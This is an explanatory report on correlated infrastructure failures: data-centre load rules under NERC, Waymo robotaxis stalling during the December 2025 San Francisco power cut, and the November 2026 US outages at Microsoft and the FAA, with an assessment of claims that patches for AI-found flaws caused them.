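NERC can send alerts, graded by urgency, to the companies on its register. In September 2025 it issued a Level 2 alert about large customers. Companies could choose whether to follow the alert's recommendations but had to answer its questions by 28 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Continues Focus on Large Load Interconnections* (2025) explained.

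From the answers, NERC concluded that companies generally lacked sufficient processes or methods for dealing with the risks from data centres and similar loads. *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations*, by MRO, one of NERC's regional partners, lists gaps in planning, modelling, commissioning and operation. According to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026), companies had also used different definitions of a "large load" and of a "forecast", so NERC warned that their demand projections to 2030 were uncertain.

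Missing models matter because planners test a grid by simulating faults. A simulation normally represents a town or a factory as demand that falls somewhat when the voltage falls, then recovers. If planners model a data centre the same way, the simulation keeps it connected after three voltage dips, when the real one would disconnect. They will then miss the problem however carefully they run the study.

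NERC followed with a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind, on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven "essential actions". "Computational load" here means data centres, AI training sites and cryptocurrency mines.

| Essential action | Responsible | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Modelling | Planners | Obtain detailed data on each site, including its backup-power settings, its protective devices and the conditions under which it reconnects |
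| 2. Studies | Planners | Find out how much load could leave after a credible fault, and tell the operators |
| 3. Changes | Planning coordinators | Review the grid again when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to another use, such as from cryptocurrency to AI |
| 4. Commissioning | Transmission owners | Check that the finished site matches its model, if possible by varying the voltage by 10% in each direction |
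| 5. Ride-through | Planners and transmission owners | Prevent ordinary faults from disconnecting these customers through the grid's own equipment, and work with owners to improve ride-through as far as their equipment allows |
| 6. Recording | Transmission owners | Install or gain access to devices that record how a site behaves in a disturbance |
| 7. Communication | Grid operators | Set up direct contact with sites so that operators can give instructions |

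Most of these actions would reduce opacity. The first three concern rules and interactions that utilities can study in advance, and the last two concern the state of the site during and after an event. The third is easy to overlook because a data centre can change a software setting without any visible change to the building. A model that was accurate the year before would then be wrong.

Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August 2026, twelve days after the loss in Virginia, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to carry out the actions. NERC also addressed the alert to the grid companies, although the data-centre owners and their suppliers held most of the information it requested.

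### A gap in the reliability standards

NERC's standards, which Congress made mandatory after the 2003 blackout, bind only the types of organisation on its register, and these did not include data-centre owners. ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, pointed out that a group of wind turbines or solar panels with a capacity of only 20 megavolt-amperes could be subject to eleven of the standards, but that there was no similar process for large loads. A data centre that drew fifty times as much power therefore had no direct duty under the standards to disclose its settings or stay connected during a fault.

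A utility could still write such duties into its contract with a new customer. But each utility would then have to discover the problem and negotiate for itself, and one that wants the business may hesitate to ask for more than its neighbours do. ESIG notes that the old arrangement caused little trouble while demand grew slowly and was spread across the country. But a single site can now use about as much power as a power station produces.

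On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year, and expected changes to NERC's register by the same date. NERC already planned to do this, but the commission wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. It also required a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

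The first set of three new standards covers modelling data and studies, operating data and communications, and the coordination and monitoring of protective equipment (NERC, 2026). The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft set the thresholds at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds exempt smaller businesses, but many sites just below them could still disconnect at the same time if they use the same protection setting.

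NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the commission in November 2026, according to Patel. Texas RE, NERC's regional partner in Texas, expected approval of NERC's standards in the first quarter of 2027.

Even then, no national rule will require a data centre to stay connected during a dip. The first set of standards gives utilities the information to predict a mass disconnection but sets no minimum for ride-through. In July 2026, NERC published a draft technical paper on such a minimum, covering how large a disturbance a site should withstand and how soon it should resume drawing power afterwards. NERC expects to turn the paper into a standard in 2027.

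Texas has moved faster. Its grid operator, ERCOT, developed its own ride-through requirements for large electronic loads, and the first sites built to meet them were about to open in November 2026, according to Cooper (2026) in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*. Cooper argues that firm rules need not slow construction. He runs a company that sells power equipment to data centres and would benefit from such rules, but the new sites will soon test his claim.

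Existing sites are a harder problem. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, said that requirements need to be in place before a load connects. Owners could probably change a dip counter's settings at little cost, but replacing a flywheel system that has to be switched back to grid power manually would be expensive. Utilities would first have to find out what equipment each site has.

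## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the affected area. Driverless taxis then stopped in traffic lanes and junctions, where some blocked buses, an ambulance and a fire crew. The taxis belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They could cross a junction with dark signals on their own, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe, and that evening they sent too many requests at once.

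Waymo's cars use learned models to interpret the street and decide how to drive. The company has described only in general terms what makes a car ask for help, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fixed rule or a learned estimate prompts the request.

### From the fire to the suspension of service

The main evidence comes from answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Waymo (2026) gave the commission a timeline and some totals. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, contains the city's records. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Waymo wanted no new rules in response to the event and the city wanted stricter ones.

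The power cut began at 13:09 and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, although Waymo says some traffic signals were out from noon. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
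| 14:20 | The first firefighters to reach the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start calling its emergency hotline |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, but a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
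| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

Suspending the service stopped new trips but left cars on the streets. Those returning to a depot probably still had to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out, which may be why reports peaked after 17:55.

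Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

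These figures support Waymo's claim that its cars usually handle dark signals correctly. They measure the disruption less well, because a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove on counts among the 96%, and possibly among the successful crossings too. But some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a failure rate.

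The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency workers recorded that they had moved stopped cars in at least four incidents, whereas Waymo knew of two. The city thinks its count is too low, because its staff were answering about 40% more emergency calls than usual and had little time to record traffic problems. It also acknowledges that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

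### Why capable cars stopped

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases it also sends a confirmation request to the company's Remote Assistance staff and waits at the junction for an answer, which usually comes promptly. Waymo's lawyer told the California Public Utilities Commission that the company had designed the cars to lean towards asking during early deployment, out of caution (*Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). This approach had worked in smaller power cuts.

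Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff answer specific requests with advice, which the car can reject. They do not watch the cars continuously. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the company's Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. A worker who deals with one junction at a time has no direct way of noticing that a whole district has lost power.

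At about 17:00 the cars' requests to staff began to arrive faster than usual, and a backlog formed. Cars waited at junctions for replies, which added to the congestion. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis also blocked others. Staff might therefore have had to free certain cars before others could move, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo at first gave a second reason for the slow answers. A spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* mentioned the power cut's effect on local connectivity, which could have slowed messages between cars and staff. Waymo's blog post and its answers to the commission mention only the backlog. A weak mobile network may have contributed, but the extra requests would have caused delays even with perfect connections.

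### How a queue forms

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The following example uses those two numbers and, for simplicity, assumes that 800 of the cars are in the area without power. The other numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published how often its remote workers get requests from cars or how long they take to answer.

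Suppose each car normally makes 0.3 requests an hour and each request takes a worker two minutes. The fleet then makes 900 requests an hour, which is 1,800 minutes of work, or about 26 minutes for each of the 70 workers. Because the requests have unrelated causes, they are spread fairly evenly. About 30 arrive in any two minutes, and chance alone would very rarely push that number above 50. A manager who looked only at normal days would think 70 workers were more than enough.

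In a power cut, one event prompts hundreds of cars to ask the same question. If *u* is the share of working time that requests take up, *n* the number of workers, *m* the minutes per request and *P* the chance that all the workers are busy, the average wait in minutes is

*P* × *m* / (*n* × (1 − *u*)).

This standard formula assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length. As *u* approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

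| Requests per hour from each car in the dark area | Requests per hour from the whole fleet | Minutes of work per worker per hour | Average wait if this continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (normal day) | 900 | 26 | Practically none |
| 1.5 | 1,860 | 53 | 4 seconds |
| 1.7 | 2,020 | 58 | 30 seconds |
| 1.75 | 2,060 | 59 | 74 seconds |
| 3 | 3,060 | 87 | No steady level |

A 9% rise in requests between the second and third rows makes the wait about eight times as long, because workers need spare time to clear requests that happen to arrive in a bunch. The team can answer 2,100 requests an hour. When 1,860 arrive, it has room for another 240 and can clear a bunch of 20 in five minutes. When 2,060 arrive, it has room for only 40, and the same bunch takes half an hour.

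In the last row, each worker receives 87 minutes of work every hour. The backlog would not grow indefinitely, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each car in the dark area sent a request after every 20 minutes of driving, the average wait would settle at around ten minutes, and about 260 of the 800 cars would be waiting at any moment. If one team answered all requests in order, cars in other cities would wait just as long.

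The real overload must have been milder or shorter than the one in this example, which would produce nearly 1,500 long stops an hour in the area without power. Waymo logged 1,593 in eleven hours. But the example may help explain why Waymo noticed little trouble for several hours. A large team answers almost at once until nearly everyone is busy, and then a small increase in requests causes long waits. The sun also set shortly before 17:00, and darkness or heavier traffic may have made the cars request help more often. Waymo's answers to the commission do not explain the timing.

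A human backup team large enough to handle independent faults can therefore fail when many cars have the same fault at once. This is a common-mode failure in which the shared part is the team. Bainbridge described how designers leave the hard cases to operators, and in a power cut those cases arrive together. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some systems, and for that oversight, the number of people on duty and the largest surge they can handle matter as much as whether a person is available in principle.

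### What the city could not see

A dispatcher who received a report of a stopped car could not tell whether it had broken down, was stuck behind another car or was waiting for an answer to a confirmation request. Three days after the power cut, Waymo publicly explained the role of these requests.

The city's usual source of information was Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately". There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called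 the hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

The city did not know how many remote workers Waymo had. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, the company's chief safety officer declined to give the number, according to Futurism. Later that month, Waymo published a worldwide total of about 70, which includes the Event Response Team. The number available on 20 December is still not public.

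At the commission's hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer said that the number of stopped cars was confidential, and the judge asked him how it could be confidential. Three weeks later the company chose to disclose the totals. The city still has no access to data on how long each stop lasted and where it happened, which it would need to work out, for example, whether cars tend to get stuck near fire stations.

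The most important number missing from the queue calculation is how often cars request help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, this question, and all refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report also criticises Waymo for using workers in the Philippines, where a message takes about 250 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 150 within the United States. That difference could matter in a sudden hazard, but it is negligible beside a queue of several minutes.

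Waymo also lacked information about its own system. It did not yet have an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and it suspended the service almost an hour after requests rose.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission in January 2026 that it had added such an alert. It can also now mark a region as having lost power, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. It promised to update its emergency procedures and its training for emergency workers.

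Reducing the number of requests is probably the most effective of these measures. In the example, lowering the rate in the dark area from 3 requests an hour to 1.5 would cut the average wait from around ten minutes to a few seconds. The company would need more than 30 extra workers to achieve the same result by hiring, and they would have little to do on most days.

The disadvantage is that remote workers check fewer of the cars' decisions at junctions that may be dangerous. How much this matters depends on how reliable those checks are. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

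Both the alert and the regional marking deal with dark signals. An earthquake or a large fire could cause many cars to request help with something else, such as debris or closed roads, and the same team would have to answer. A more general safeguard would be for cars to leave the traffic lane when an answer takes too long. Several companies told Markey that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a car at the front of a queue at a junction may have nowhere to pull over.

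Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, described the event to Mexico Business News as an "operational management failure" in which too many cars needed help at once. On this view, Waymo could have limited the damage without new software by recalling its cars in the early afternoon.

### What California required

Two state agencies share responsibility for driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the cars to drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) permits companies to carry passengers in them.

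The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the department had published a first draft in August 2024, so the rules were not mainly a response to the power cut. Before the rules were adopted, the DMV had learned of stranded cars only from the news and social media, and its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. The provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

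The table compares the events of 20 December with the main provisions listed in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the Assembly's paper.

| Rule | Likely effect in a similar power cut |
| --- | --- |
| Companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds | Dispatchers should no longer spend most of an hour on hold |
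| Local emergency officials can close an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes | This could clear the streets around a fire, unless the cars are waiting for remote staff |
| Companies must report immobilised cars, including how long each one stood and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle | The DMV would learn of the worst cases only |
| Remote staff must meet standards for licensing and training | This would not shorten the queue |
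| The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather | The DMV could limit a fleet that its owner cannot manage in an emergency |

Under the reporting rule, a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. By the city's calculation, that applied to at most 64 stops on 20 December. The reports would omit the other 1,500 or so, in which the car eventually drove on, even though a slow answer from remote staff would typically cause this kind of stop. The CPUC collects data on every stop of two minutes or more, but companies can claim that the data is confidential.

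In February 2026 the city asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to close such gaps. It wanted every company to prepare an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, test it in joint exercises and give cities data on stops when they request it. The city argued that "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". The queue calculation supports this, at least where staffing does not grow with the fleet.

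In September, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) proposed rules on permits, airport services and the public description of where and in what conditions each company's cars may drive. It does not cover emergency plans or the confidentiality of data on stops, which the commission left for later. The commission could vote on the proposal from 8 October.

No federal standards govern remote assistance for autonomous vehicles. Senator Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the practice, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

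### Later stoppages in San Francisco

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic after the Fourth of July fireworks in the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many cars again had trouble at the same time for the same reason, but the reported causes were congestion and empty batteries, and there is no clear evidence that remote staff were overloaded. The mayor then asked the state for standards for driverless fleets during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

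In November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, including one incident in which three of them drove into the same closure. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the order. The fault was different from the one in the power cut, but cars that all run the same software would be expected to make the same mistakes.

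A storm on 18 November 2026 was a closer test. Several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry, puts the pause at about 11:00 and reports the company's statement that it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand. This was a sensible precaution because a smaller fleet makes fewer requests, but it depended on a forecast, which would not be available for a substation fire or an earthquake.

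## The American outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of faults in the United States interrupted email, flights, bank payments and some government systems. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had no evidence linking the outages to one another or to an attacker. Several politicians and executives nevertheless suggested that artificial intelligence (AI) was an indirect common cause, because it had begun to find security flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. The two best-documented failures, at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), involved conventional software and network equipment, and there is no good evidence that AI contributed to either.

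### Six days of failures

EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) collects most of the official statements. Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) adds Apple to the list.

| Organisation | What failed | Cause it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Email and many other services, 12–13 November | A software defect that appeared under heavy load |
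| FAA | Radio and radar links, 13 November | A flood of messages on its telecommunications network |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some transactions, delayed on 16 November | A software bug in hardware on its own premises |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Some internal systems | Planned maintenance |
| Workday, which supplies personnel and payroll software | Service to one group of customers, which it suspended while it investigated | A fault in its disaster-recovery systems that left data inconsistent |
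| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An update that it did not describe |

Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. U.S. Bank said its own systems were working but that payments involving another institution could be late.

Whether six failures in six days could be a coincidence depends on how often such failures normally happen. If they occur independently at an average of two a week, six or more will fall in a six-day period about 0.8% of the time, or roughly once every two years. If the average is one a month, the chance is less than one in ten million. No American body publishes a count that would show which average is closer. Journalists also look harder for outages after the first big one, so a cluster can seem denser than it is.

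### How Microsoft's email servers failed

Exchange Online is the email service in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of office software. Users connect to it through gateway servers, which pass each request to the right mailbox. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden defect in Windows made these servers stop responding under increased load. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used, not standard installations of Windows.

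Microsoft had deployed the defective software in July. Its laboratory tests missed the problem because the simulated traffic and the hardware did not match real conditions, an executive said in Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026). Newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the laboratory, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

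The defect caused no widespread trouble until 12 November, when three things happened together. Planned maintenance had taken some gateway servers out of use, removing nearly 14% of capacity, according to Microsoft's preliminary review. Traffic from Teams, the company's chat and video service, then moved to the same gateways through failover, the automatic transfer of work from one set of machines to another. North American demand was also at its daily peak. Microsoft said the gateways would normally have coped with all three at once.

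Suppose, for example, that there are 100 servers, each designed to handle 100 units of traffic, but the defect makes a server hang when its traffic exceeds 85 units.

| Situation | Total traffic | Servers working | Traffic per server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak email, all servers | 6,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Peak email, maintenance | 6,000 | 86 | 70 |
| Peak email and Teams, all servers | 7,500 | 100 | 75 |
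| Off-peak email and Teams, maintenance | 6,000 | 86 | 70 |
| Peak email and Teams, maintenance | 7,500 | 86 | 87 |
| The same, after 12 servers hang | 7,500 | 74 | 101 |

Any two of the three conditions leave the load on every server below 85, so a company could go for months without seeing the defect. All three together push the load to 87, which would be harmless without the defect. Once the first servers hang, the system redirects their traffic to the rest. After twelve have hung, the load on the others exceeds what they were designed for, and even a server without the defect would fail.

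Restarting the servers would not be enough in this example, because at least 89 would have to be working to bring the load below 85, and only 86 are available. Engineers would first have to turn some traffic away, finish the maintenance or wait for demand to fall. If they brought the servers back a few at a time without limiting traffic, each group would immediately be overwhelmed.

Microsoft's servers failed in roughly this way. Lacsina reported in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* that the service automatically redistributed traffic when capacity became unavailable, and that at the worst point more than 80% of the affected gateway servers were unresponsive. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and also affected services that depended on Exchange Online, including SharePoint, Copilot and the security product Defender.

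As at FirstEnergy and NATS, switching to other machines did not help, because they ran the same faulty software. Failover can also make an outage worse when the load itself causes the fault, because the fault moves with the load. The Teams failover also linked two services that users had reason to think were separate. An office that planned to use Teams if its email failed could not have known that the two might share a gateway.

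Customers could do little except wait or use another company's product. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) notes that Microsoft's planned repairs run into 2027 and that some have no date yet.

### How a router installation stopped American flights

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, controllers in much of the United States began to have trouble with their radios and radar. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency had a technical problem at about 15:30 Eastern time and halted departures nationwide as a precaution. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported that the problem affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports and that traffic resumed at 20:15.

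The fault was in the FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure, a network that carries controllers' radio conversations and radar data between sites. L3Harris, a government contractor, has run it since 2002 and is moving it from copper wires to optical fibre. Much of the old equipment uses time-division multiplexing, which gives each connection a fixed, recurring slot on a shared line. Newer equipment sends data in packets as it arrives, so the FAA needs devices that translate between the two.

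FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the sequence to a House subcommittee on 1 December, as NPR reported in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

1. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. The technician returned on 13 November. The main fibre line at the site had a fault that he did not know about, and this kept him from configuring the device properly.
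3. He forced the change through.
4. This set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", and signals flooded the network.

The flood amounted to 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, which is very little for modern equipment but was apparently enough to destabilise the old devices. The exact mechanism is not public. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it a loop of data, and the FAA later disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, which suggests that broadcast messages were likely circulating repeatedly. A device that broadcasts sends a message to every neighbour. If the network contains a loop, the message can return to a device that has already sent it, which then sends it again.

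L3Harris traced the flood to two possible sources, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Scribner (2026) reports in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that the network stabilised after the company blocked traffic from both. Blocking both was a sensible way to restore service quickly, but investigators then had to work out which site was responsible.

Controllers had backup radios and procedures for losing a frequency, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Those procedures suit a failure at one site. When the same network serves most of the country's centres, a neighbouring centre may be unable to help, so stopping departures was the safest option left. As in the British flight-plan failure, the restriction kept aircraft safe but disrupted passengers' journeys. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but cautioned that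 the ground stop did not cause all of them. Later reports gave a total of more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, affecting 1.5 million passengers.

### Three accounts of the same fault

In its explanation, issued on 30 November, L3Harris (2026) said that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent change of one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, and that the result was a "flooding" of messages. It said it had taken immediate measures to prevent a repeat and had asked the router's manufacturer, which it did not name, for a software change.

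Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, disagreed. According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE said the device was a bridge between old circuits and packet networks, not a router. HPE also said that the device "performed exactly as it was configured" and that nobody had asked HPE for the software change. The routers the FAA is replacing come from Cisco, which declined to comment.

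Bedford blamed a bad installation and a bad configuration, but he added that they revealed a design flaw that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined". Despite the argument over blame, these accounts can be reconciled. The forced installation could have started the flood, an incompatibility could have kept it going, and the old equipment could have been too weak to withstand it.

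Each party also had something at stake. L3Harris has a $1.7 billion contract to upgrade the network, potentially worth twice that. The administration was seeking $30 billion for air traffic control days before the ground stop and raised its request to $50 billion days after, so its officials had a reason to stress the network's age. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told The Washington Post that investigators had not reached a final conclusion.

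The government has pointed out that 68 similar devices caused no trouble, but this is limited evidence that the others are safe. If one installation in a hundred had the dangerous combination of conditions, there would still be about a 50% chance of 68 installations in a row succeeding. The FAA is replacing some 2,000 routers, so the same rate would lead to about 20 failures. Officials paused installation of the new devices on 17 November.

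The fibre fault was a hidden state, and the clash between devices was a hidden interaction. The FAA also had poor visibility into its own network. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had wholly insufficient equipment for monitoring it. According to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026), he also said that the company would not hand over its logs: "I can't get the logs because they own it." L3Harris disputed that it had withheld network test logs. The FAA had also been unable to interview the technician.

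Duffy accepted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better, and said it had been hard to hire people with the necessary skills. His department asked its inspector general to examine L3Harris's testing, installation work and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The FAA also planned to bring in another company to monitor L3Harris. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and said it would invest in better monitoring.

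### Did AI cause any of the outages?

Around 18 November, The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. The report relied on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked the NSA and bank outages to badly applied patches, which are software changes that correct flaws.

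On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to what Betz (2026) called "real-time AI cybersecurity patching" in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. Moynihan is the most senior person to have made the claim publicly, and he runs one of the affected banks.

| Outage | Who blamed patches for AI-found flaws | What the organisation said | Strength of the case |
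| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banks | Unnamed sources, Warner's office and, in general terms, Moynihan | JPMorgan cited a software bug | Plausible for the industry, unproven for any particular outage |
| NSA | Unnamed sources and Warner's office | Planned maintenance | Plausible, but without published evidence |
| Microsoft | Nobody with a specific account | A defect deployed in July; it ruled out AI | Very weak, given a detailed report of another cause |
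| FAA | Nobody with a specific account | A faulty installation on an old network | Very weak, since the work was a planned replacement |
| Apple and Workday | Nobody with a specific account | An undescribed update; a disaster-recovery fault | No useful evidence |

Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the Sun's central claim misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given other explanations. This objection is fair for the FAA but goes too far for JPMorgan and the NSA, whose explanations are too brief to settle the matter. Installing a patch is a kind of maintenance, and a patch can introduce a software bug, so their explanations could both be true even if a security fix caused the outage.

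The dispute also fails to distinguish between AI finding a flaw, writing the correction, and installing it on a working system. The claims about the NSA and the banks mostly concern AI finding flaws, with people under pressure writing and installing the corrections. Bank of America had reportedly hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model, so people were evidently doing much of the patching there. Betz's phrase could describe either human or automatic patching. No public evidence shows that an AI system made the change that caused any of these outages.

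The distinction affects the remedy. If an AI agent had altered a payment system on its own, the bank would need to limit what the agent could do. If AI only produced a long list of flaws, the bank needs better ways to decide which to fix first and to test the fixes.

### Why more patches can mean more failures

Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose an organisation has to install every fix, and each one has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. The chance of at least one such outage in the month would be 13%, up from 1.7% a year earlier.

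That calculation treats each fix separately, but fixes can also interact. A set of 170 fixes contains about 14,000 pairs, and a set of 1,400 contains nearly a million, 68 times as many. In most pairs the two fixes are unrelated, and a supplier tests its own fixes together, but a bank runs them alongside other companies' products and its own old programs. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

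Installing fixes quickly can also make each one riskier. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, acknowledged that staff do not always have time to test every update fully. Installing fixes may mean taking machines out of service, which leaves less spare capacity for a failover. Microsoft's outage began while maintenance had reduced capacity, although its report does not link that maintenance to flaws found by AI. Organisations that use the same software tend to receive the same urgent fix on the same day, so a defect in that fix can cause a common-mode failure.

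The main reply is that leaving a known flaw unpatched is worse. Attackers have AI tools too, and once a supplier publishes a fix, they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Steinhauer compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which disrupts traffic but is better than a collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies work through the backlog.

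An example shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose a week of extra testing lowers the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and a successful attack would do fifty times as much damage as an outage. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful attack by less than 0.03 percentage points. The increase could easily be greater than that for a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach, but it may well be smaller for one in a machine with no outside connection.

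However, the bank's own calculation leaves out the effect on others. An outage at one bank can delay payments at another, as U.S. Bank warned, and the harm is again greatest when many banks fail together. Banks can reduce this risk without leaving flaws unpatched for long by fixing the most exposed systems first, installing each patch on a small share of machines before the rest, and keeping a tested way to undo it. Regulators could also check whether many banks install the same patch at the same hour.

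### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a comparable failure on 19 and 20 October 2025. It interrupted services including Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and several British banks. Within days AWS published a review that lets outsiders follow the failure step by step. The part that failed was conventional software with no machine learning.

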